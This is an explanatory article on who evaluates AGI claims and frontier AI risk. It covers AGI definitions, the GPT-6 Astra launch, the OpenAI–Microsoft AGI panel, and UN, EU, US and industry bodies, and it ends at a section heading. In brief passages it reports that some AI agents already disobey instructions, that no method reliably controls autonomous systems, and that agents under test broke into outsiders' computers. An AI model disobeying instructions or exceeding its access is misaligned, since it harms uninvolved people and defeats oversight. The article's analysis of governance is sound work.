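# Ethicists and Legal Experts on the Bodies That Evaluate AGI

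## What is an AGI evaluation body, and has one ever existed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers and companies disagree about what would qualify, and no system is generally accepted as AGI. An AGI evaluation body is a group of people, standing or temporary, who judge whether a system is AGI, how dangerous it is, or what anyone may do with it. Government institutes, company committees and independent test-makers already do parts of this work on the most capable AI models, mostly with technical tests. But such a body also has to settle some moral or legal issues, which raises the question of whether ethicists (people trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics) and legal experts (practising lawyers, judges and legal scholars) should belong to it too.

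### Three definitions and one model

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found no change in the charter since at least March 2019. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the definition requires both broad ability across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every step. OpenAI attached no list of occupations, no test and no figure for "most".

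In 2023, *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. It sorted systems by how general they are and how well they perform, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". Its ratings, now out of date, classed ChatGPT and its rivals at the time as emerging AGI. On this scheme, AGI in the weakest sense already existed, and the remaining question was what level a system had reached.

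*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) returns to a single threshold, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, hearing, and storing long-term memories. These come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total and AGI requires 100%, so excelling at mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, scored a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

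OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how far apart these definitions are. "Welcome to the AGI era," the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him more bluntly as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he avoided the question when asked whether OpenAI was now officially declaring AGI, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, and replied that AGI is not a sharply bounded threshold that anyone can measure mathematically. The launch materials made no formal claim either.

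The most discussed outside evidence came from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark puts an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter test cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard test.

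Many news stories compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had measured on the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The Next Web explained this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage.

ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, credited the model with "meaningful progress towards generalization" in a post quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He also recalled that ARC Prize had warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. Kamradt's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI's launch post quoted Kamradt on Astra "effectively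 reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim only about performance on that test.

Under the charter's definition, the relevant evidence is how well Astra does at work, and that evidence is mixed. Business Standard lists scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks in 44 occupations. None of these figures settles whether Astra outperforms humans at *most* valuable work, but they make Brockman's remark look more like a hunch than a measurement. Under the 2023 levels, Astra is surely AGI of some grade, since chatbots three years older were, and only the percentile is in dispute. Under the ten-ability definition, a puzzle benchmark tests on-the-spot reasoning and perhaps working memory, but not whether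 the model could remember next month what it learned today.

The gap between Astra's two scores also involves memory, the area Hendrycks and colleagues were most suspicious of. They used the term "capability contortions" for strengths in one area that hide weaknesses in another, such as a huge working memory standing in for long-term memory. A defender of the 99.9% score could reasonably reply that people also remember what they tried a moment ago, so a test that takes most of that memory away may understate the model's ability. A body ordered to decide whether Astra is AGI would first have to choose a definition and a test set-up, and that choice would largely determine its answer.

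### Four jobs for one body

An AGI evaluation body might classify a system, assess its risk, advise the people who decide whether to permit it, or make that decision itself. The same people could do all four jobs, but the mix of factual, moral and legal questions differs from job to job.

Classification involves moral and legal judgment, though it looks the most factual because it depends on how the model performed, on which tasks, and with what software around it. Somebody has to choose which human abilities count, and that is a moral choice, though not an obvious one. A definition based on economic value, for example, gives little weight to what people do for each other without pay. Legal questions arise as soon as the label has consequences. If a contract depends on a company "declaring" AGI, someone has to decide whether a president's words at a press briefing amount to a declaration.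 Lawyers ordinarily handle questions like this, and no benchmark can answer them.

The factual questions about risk are what the system can do and how likely it is to do harm. OpenAI found that Astra can discover unknown software vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself, which crosses the "Critical" threshold in the company's internal safety framework. OpenAI then released the model, restricting its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, and said that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Testing can measure how well the safeguards work. Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable for people who never agreed to bear it is a moral judgment, which security engineers have no special training to make. The legal questions are whether any statute sets its own limit and who would be liable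 if the safeguards failed.

An adviser needs to know which precautions would work and has to judge what the developer ought to do, which means weighing delay against benefit and one group's interests against another's. There is less to the legal side, but it is easy to underrate. It covers whether anyone has to ask for the advice and what follows if they ignore it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the United States has a pre-release review of advanced models, but that it is voluntary and disclaims any power to approve models before release. Europe has no pre-release check. So neither arrangement gave an outside body the power to hold back Astra's launch.

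OpenAI's founders discussed the remaining element, the power to say no, before the company existed. In October 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed to Elon Musk a "Safety Board" that would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with the two of them as its first members. The email is among the court exhibits collected in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A few months earlier Altman had suggested that five people should decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" wherever the answer wasn't obvious: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. This would have handed an openly moral question to a group of technology entrepreneurs, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Two years later Musk pictured a larger board whose members would have a deep understanding of technology and "strong & sensible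 morals", but he didn't suggest how anyone would assess their morals.

OpenAI has a safety committee whose chair, Zico Kolter, told reporters that it can "request delays of model releases" until certain mitigations are in place, according to Fortune (2025). Whether the mitigations work is a factual question, whether a delay is justified when it withholds benefits from people is a moral one, and whether the company must grant the committee's requests is a legal one, which the word "request" leaves largely unanswered. A body that permits and forbids needs a source for its power, such as a statute, a contract or a company's bylaws, and a procedure that would survive a challenge from whoever it ruled against.

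The Astra launch suggests that the AGI label may matter less for safety than its prominence implies. OpenAI restricted the model because of a finding about cyberattacks, and would have had the same reason to do so even if everyone had agreed that Astra was nowhere near AGI. A body that only classifies models could therefore classify them correctly without making anyone safer.

### The clause

Only one panel has been charged by contract with verifying AGI, and its whole job was classification. It grew out of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft got a commercial licence to what OpenAI described as "pre-AGI technologies", with the odd condition that Microsoft's rights to the technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The condition presumably had a moral purpose, since OpenAI had promised that AGI would benefit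 all of humanity, and an exclusive licence for one software company fits badly with that promise.

The decision belonged to OpenAI alone, as Fortune (2025) explained, and specifically to its board. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. They worried more once the models became valuable, reportedly fearing that OpenAI might declare AGI early to get out of the deal.

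The test for AGI that the board would have applied reportedly differed between OpenAI's 2019 and 2023 agreements with Microsoft. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit when Musk's lawsuit against the two companies came to trial in 2026. It uses the charter's definition nearly word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The companies never disclosed the 2023 agreement, but The Information reported on it in December 2024. According to a summary of that report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems with the *ability to generate* the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

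This is a strange definition of intelligence. Money is easier to count than cognition, although "ability to generate" requires a forecast rather than a reading of the accounts. The definition also reverses the purpose of the clause, because investors would lose their rights only when the technology could generate everything they could ever claim. The cap on their profits was high, too. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that it was larger than 90% of public companies and so not "terribly constraining", in an email that GeekWire found among documents from the Musk case. A test of profit can also easily give a different result from a test of ability. A system might outdo people at most jobs and earn little because competitors sell something just as good, while a much narrower system might earn a fortune.

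### The panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and needed Microsoft's approval to do so. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its 2019 investment had given it approval rights over changes of structure. OpenAI announced the resulting agreement on 28 October 2025 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). Under its terms, once OpenAI declares AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel".

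Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, wrote that the panel's determination would trigger major changes in how the two companies share technology and revenue. The published terms support this, but little of this arrangement remained after the companies next renegotiated, six months later.

| | Terms of 28 October 2025 | Terms of 27 April 2026 |
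|---|---|---|
| Who settles whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | No AGI trigger |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Through 2030, under a total cap, whatever the technology does |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
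| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Where OpenAI may sell access | Its programming interface only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud provider |

If the panel had confirmed AGI under the October terms, OpenAI would no longer have had to share revenue with Microsoft or been tied to Azure, and Microsoft would have lost access to its research methods. Microsoft therefore had good reason to want the panel to reject the claim or never be asked. But it also owned roughly 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion, so its shares would have made up for some of the lost payments. A declaration would apparently also have lifted a limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use if it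 built AGI from OpenAI's technology. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake in what sounds like a scientific question. That is a fair argument for bringing in outsiders, and the panel was an improvement on a board that judged its own company's claim.

The panel was a limited improvement because it could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. It could have stopped a premature declaration, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could have done nothing about a late one, or about a company that built AGI and kept quiet about it. The public, which wasn't a party to the contract, might well care more about a late or missing declaration than a premature one.

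A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized the companies for giving no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the expert panel and no indication of who would sit on it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared neither a definition nor a timeline when they appeared together on a podcast. Earlier that year, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had dismissed claims to an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in its *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but it stated neither. An outsider could not have told from this whether the panel was to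 apply the charter's test, the $100 billion test or another one.

The companies' public statements on the partnership don't name the panel's members or give its criteria or rules of procedure, and neither does the press coverage. Securities filings or further trial exhibits may yet include some of these details. There is no sign that the panel ever met, and it had no reason to, since OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force. The panel's independence is hard to assess with no members named. "Independent" might have meant that members held no shares in either company, that neither company had picked them, or only that neither employed them.

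The published terms also gave the panel no moral question to decide. They come closest in the line that extends Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". Deciding which guardrails are appropriate is partly a moral judgment, and the companies didn't assign it to the panel or anyone else. The panel's verdict would have shifted money and intellectual property without addressing whether to release such a system, who should benefit from it or who might suffer.

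The panel may have been meant only to settle a technical point in a contract. Commercial contracts often name an outside expert for this purpose, for example to value a block of shares, and the expert isn't expected to consider broader questions about the company. A narrow panel is sensible for a narrow dispute, but whether a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" is a much broader question than what shares are worth. Without a published method, the experts would have had to decide what counts as work, as value and as most. Legal training would have helped them read the clause, and some philosophical training would have helped them notice how much it left open.

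Commercial renegotiations both created and ended the panel, which existed on paper for one day short of six months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, Microsoft feared that this would breach the Azure contract, and Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out new terms in person. OpenAI's announcement of 27 April 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026), doesn't contain the term AGI. It sets the revenue share to end in 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, drew the same conclusion and added that the panel was gone too and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI.

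About four months later, Brockman said he thought "we're there." Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent Astra to the panel with the revenue share at stake, so reporters could have questioned him more pointedly, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have reviewed his remarks before the briefing. By September, nothing in the published agreement depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and he could call it the AGI era without anyone having to verify the claim.

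## Which bodies assess the most capable AI today, and who sits on them?

When OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their expert panel in April 2026, nobody took over its job of checking a claim to have achieved AGI. The bodies that assess advanced AI in December 2026 do other work, such as summarizing research for governments or checking whether a company's safety controls work. Only one of them, a European group, exists to give ethical advice. None of the expert panels can stop a company from releasing a model.

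The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States do most of the hands-on government testing of frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models). Both are staffed offices rather than panels with members, and both test by agreement with the developers. The other bodies mostly rely on tests run by others.

| Body | Job | Power over a release | Who picks and who pays |
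|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly report on opportunities, risks and impacts | None | General Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's list; UN offices supply the secretariat |
| AGI panel of former General Assembly presidents | Report on AGI, May 2025 | None | The former presidents convened it |
| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Opinions and alerts on general-purpose models | Indirect, because the European Commission can act on an alert | European Commission |
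| Advisory forum under the AI Act | Advice from interested groups | None | European Commission |
| European Group on Ethics | Ethical advice on science and technology | None | European Commission |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary government review of frontier models | None | Federal government |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House Accord | Checks on a company's own controls | Whatever the company grants | Each company |
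| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing standards, incident reporting, certifying auditors | Not settled | The industry |

### One philosopher among forty

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel reports once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and may publish shorter briefs on topics it chooses. Its members pull together existing research, and do not test models, set rules or enforce standards. If a company declared that it had built AGI, the panel could write a brief about the claim, but would depend on the evidence that the company and outside testers chose to share.

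More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025 for the panel's 40 seats, about 65 for each seat. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. The same three organizations now supply staff for the panel's secretariat, although the UN says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. The FAQ describes this support but gives no budget and names no funder.

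The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel for three years. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026).

The selectors looked first for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, then for an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. No country may have more than two members, and the criteria reserve no seats for any profession. The short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page include one philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, a professor in Vienna who works on the ethics of AI. They describe nobody as a lawyer, judge or legal scholar.

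The biographies are two or three sentences long, so they could easily omit a law degree. Two other members work close to law or ethics. Andrei Neznamov works on AI governance at Sberbank, the Russian bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights online. The panel also includes a journalist (Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs it), a physician and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Nearly all of the remaining 34 are computer scientists, AI researchers, engineers or physicists. Some study "responsible AI" or the social effects of algorithms, so they have practice with moral questions but not an ethicist's usual training.

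The panel may have good reason to include few ethicists and lawyers, since it is a scientific body that has to describe evidence without prescribing policy. But the FAQ also lists ethical implications and human rights among the topics the panel could take up, and it has only one philosopher to cover them.

Technology companies are better represented than ethicists. Five members work for large companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank) and others founded smaller firms, while only one member is an ethicist. All members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The FAQ mentions no rule requiring members to step aside when the panel discusses their employer's products. On the day of the vote, Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said helped manage a state-owned bank. He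 was apparently referring to Neznamov. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the report found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, growing evidence that some already don't, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The panel also found that the industry is concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China holding 15%.

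Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, said that science can't currently rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. The panel's mandate leaves governments to decide whether people should accept that risk. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General and a diplomat, went further at the launch and advised governments "do not wait". The panel's next regular audience is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the event's UN web page.

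The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a much smaller group linked to the UN, has dealt with AGI specifically. Its members are the people who have served as president of the Assembly. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, where retired politicians sometimes show better judgment than they did in office. The council convened a panel of AGI experts, which released a report in May 2025 on what the General Assembly should urgently consider.

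Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, chaired that panel. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) lists Bengio as a member, so the best-known scientist on the UN's official panel had already advised on AGI through this unofficial one. Glenn also notes that the former presidents discussed the report at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Despite this access, the group had no vote or budget line, and companies had no obligation to pay attention to it.

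### Europe's separate ethics group

The European Union is the only place on this list where an expert panel's opinion can start a legal process. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed two bodies to help it apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One is a scientific panel of 60 experts. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) lists the panel's subjects as general-purpose models, their systemic risks, how to classify and assess them, and cross-border market surveillance.

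The Act's relevant category is general-purpose models "with systemic risk"; it doesn't use the term AGI. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others, including after an alert from the scientific panel. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the panel alerts the Commission to a dangerous model, the Commission can investigate and eventually restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The panel's experts can't do any of this themselves, but their alerts carry more legal weight than anything the UN panel publishes.

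The AI Act requires the Commission to choose the scientific panel's members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. A law professor who knows the technology well could qualify, but the Act doesn't require the panel to include one. The advisory forum draws more broadly on industry, start-ups, civil society and universities, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat. That seat guarantees human rights law a place in the forum, which can give advice, but there is no such guarantee for the panel, which can issue alerts.

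A separate group, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, advises the European Commission on ethics, either on request or on its own initiative. A support team gathers research for it. AI is one of many topics the group covers, and its recent and forthcoming advice also addresses reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, authoritarian populism and ultra-processed food.

On 16 November 2026 it published a joint statement on AI with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The Commission called this unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The two groups think traditional safeguards are no longer enough. They want the Commission to keep existing law strong and to let low-risk uses advance faster than dangerous ones. They also want stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly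 autonomous or hard to reverse.

The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies that develop them or on developers outside Europe. A publicly funded European laboratory could meet both conditions, while a standards body run by American companies would meet neither. The paper also calls for continuous monitoring and incident reporting, including reports of near misses, so that evaluation continues after a model goes on sale.

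The abstract recommends more scientific and technical expertise, better evaluation infrastructure and more technological sovereignty. It doesn't recommend putting ethicists or lawyers on the evaluation teams, even though an ethics group co-wrote it. The simplest explanation is probably that Europe is short of computing power and engineers who can test frontier models, but has plenty of philosophers and legal experts. Still, this leaves the ethicists as outside advisers who take no part in the testing.

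The joint statement calls for protecting human agency. DG Humana, a small American nonprofit, asked *whose* agency that is, a question this arrangement may miss. It imagined a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She can change any placement, but has only 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds each. An evaluator could confirm that the tool works and that a human can override it, even though the applicants have no say. Someone has to decide to include the applicants' position in the evaluation, and a technical team may not think of it.

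### A one-page accord

Little about the voluntary US pre-release review is public. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 through an order that applies to "covered frontier models". PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* noted that he had revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 17 months earlier. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed ending Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies among Trump's achievements.

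In September a group of organizations asked the administration to publish the framework for these reviews. They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that if the government reviews the most powerful models, the public must be able to oversee the government. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or whether any of them has legal or ethical training.

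The administration's second measure relies on the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, and doesn't refer to AGI or anything beyond it.) According to a law firm's analysis, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to maintain them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. These steps are all voluntary, and the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law.

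The companies fixed dates for these promises when they met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to Reuters, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but only said they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Each company should therefore have its auditor a month before the standards are due. That could be sensible, since an auditor needs time to prepare, but it also means the companies are choosing their auditors before they have finished writing the standards to be audited against.

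The auditor checks only whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on a model that most people would consider too dangerous to release, as long as the controls worked the way the company said they would. Crowell & Moring mention no professional requirements for the auditor or the members of the board committee.

Two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October, built their careers in law: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The other two are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump's list of groups for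 them to consult includes consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The religious organizations are the closest the list comes to ethicists. All four leaders are government officials who answer to the president, so having lawyers among them doesn't make the force independent.

Some states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Illinois now requires safety audits under SB 315. The Accord lets a company hire any auditor it considers independent, a weakness that California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, address by creating a process for validating AI auditors. A state that validates auditors decides what they must know and which ties to a developer disqualify them. This process would also be a natural place for legislators to require some legal or ethical competence, if they want it. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation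 along with rules on risk management and corporate governance.

### The brokers' model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for the United States to create an organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the organization would need substantial funding, mostly from industry. He wanted the money to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs.

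There is a strong practical case for an evaluation body funded by AI companies. Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies pay most of them more than governments can. The obvious worry is that such a body has reason to go easy on the companies that fund it. At FINRA, government oversight partly addresses this problem, since the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and can overrule it.

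OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

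Accounts of the plan come from unnamed sources, and Stan's outlet hadn't confirmed them independently. The working group had reportedly considered several well-known people as chief executive. It hadn't announced a board, a method of appointment or any seats for particular professions. Its founders could therefore still write ethicists and lawyers into the rules, which makes it the easiest of these bodies to influence on this question.

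Hassabis may be open to the idea. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now spends more time on policy. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, King Charles III launched principles for AI that companies had helped draft. Hassabis said at the event that AI raises deep questions "that cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). His July proposal, at least as reported, mentioned only technical talent. Perhaps he thinks separate bodies should handle testing and the deeper questions, which is roughly how Europe has divided them.

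### The case against

Critics of these bodies disagree with each other on most other issues, and their objections are not all about the same thing.

The United States objects to the UN panel on grounds of authority. Before the vote in February, the US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. In a New Delhi speech quoted by Common Dreams, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and blamed "bureaucracies and centralized control" for standing in the way of a better future.

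The charge of regulation is a weak argument against this panel, because the panel can't regulate anything. A stronger version is that shared assessments lead to shared rules. Governments hear the panel's findings at the Dialogue, the findings become the accepted account of the risks, and countries that lag behind in AI could then use that account to press for limits on those that lead. This prediction is plausible. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The prospect of such rules counts against the panel only for those who think the rules would be bad. Most governments that voted evidently didn't consider that risk a reason to go without the science.

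The US position also disadvantages the United States. American companies build many of the leading models, so an international panel will find it harder to learn about those models without Washington's cooperation. The panel does include two Americans, both computer scientists, who serve as individuals.

Industry bodies face nearly the opposite complaint, that they put power in too few hands. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has an interest too, since his company competes with the three drafting the standards, but he has a point: a testing requirement that Google would barely notice could ruin a smaller developer. Crowell & Moring see a similar legal risk in the Accord,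 whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development.

Gomez's complaint is a better argument for including outsiders on a body than for having no body. Members from smaller companies would help, as would people with no stake in any developer. Ethicists and lawyers could fill some of those places, although their profession alone wouldn't make them independent.

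Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, doubts the need for collective control. Nvidia makes the chips that run most frontier models, so it would lose sales in a slowdown. Huang has said that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science" and that making them is irresponsible. In September the king invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss safety. Around that time, Huang argued that each company is responsible for deploying its AI safely and opposed a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026). The White House Accord, which Nvidia signed, similarly states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

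Leaving responsibility with the developer has some merit, because a developer knows its system better than any outside panel. It also avoids disputes over blame. If an outside body approves a model that later causes harm, the developer can point to the approval, and the body can point to what the developer didn't disclose. But each company would also judge whether it had met its responsibility, with billions of dollars at stake. Companies can be responsible for their systems and still have others assess them, just as many countries inspect cars even though drivers are responsible for them.

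Huang seems to accept a limit. Freedom Bunker reports that, days after the meeting in Scotland, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Shutting down a lab would be a harsher penalty than any the UN panel, the Accord or the planned standards authority could impose. Someone would first have to find that the lab had failed, and the lab itself is unlikely to do so.

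## What moral and legal questions would AGI put before such a body?

Deciding that a lab has failed involves questions that evaluators can't settle with benchmarks. Several of these became practical in 2026, when some of the AI agents that companies were testing broke into computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. More capable systems would raise the same problems on a larger scale, whether or not these agents count as AGI. An evaluation body would have to consider who is responsible for such harm, whether agents should obey the law, whether an agent could have moral or legal standing of its own, what testers may do to outsiders, and who may accept the risks of AGI on everyone else's behalf.

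### The agent and the Medicare portal

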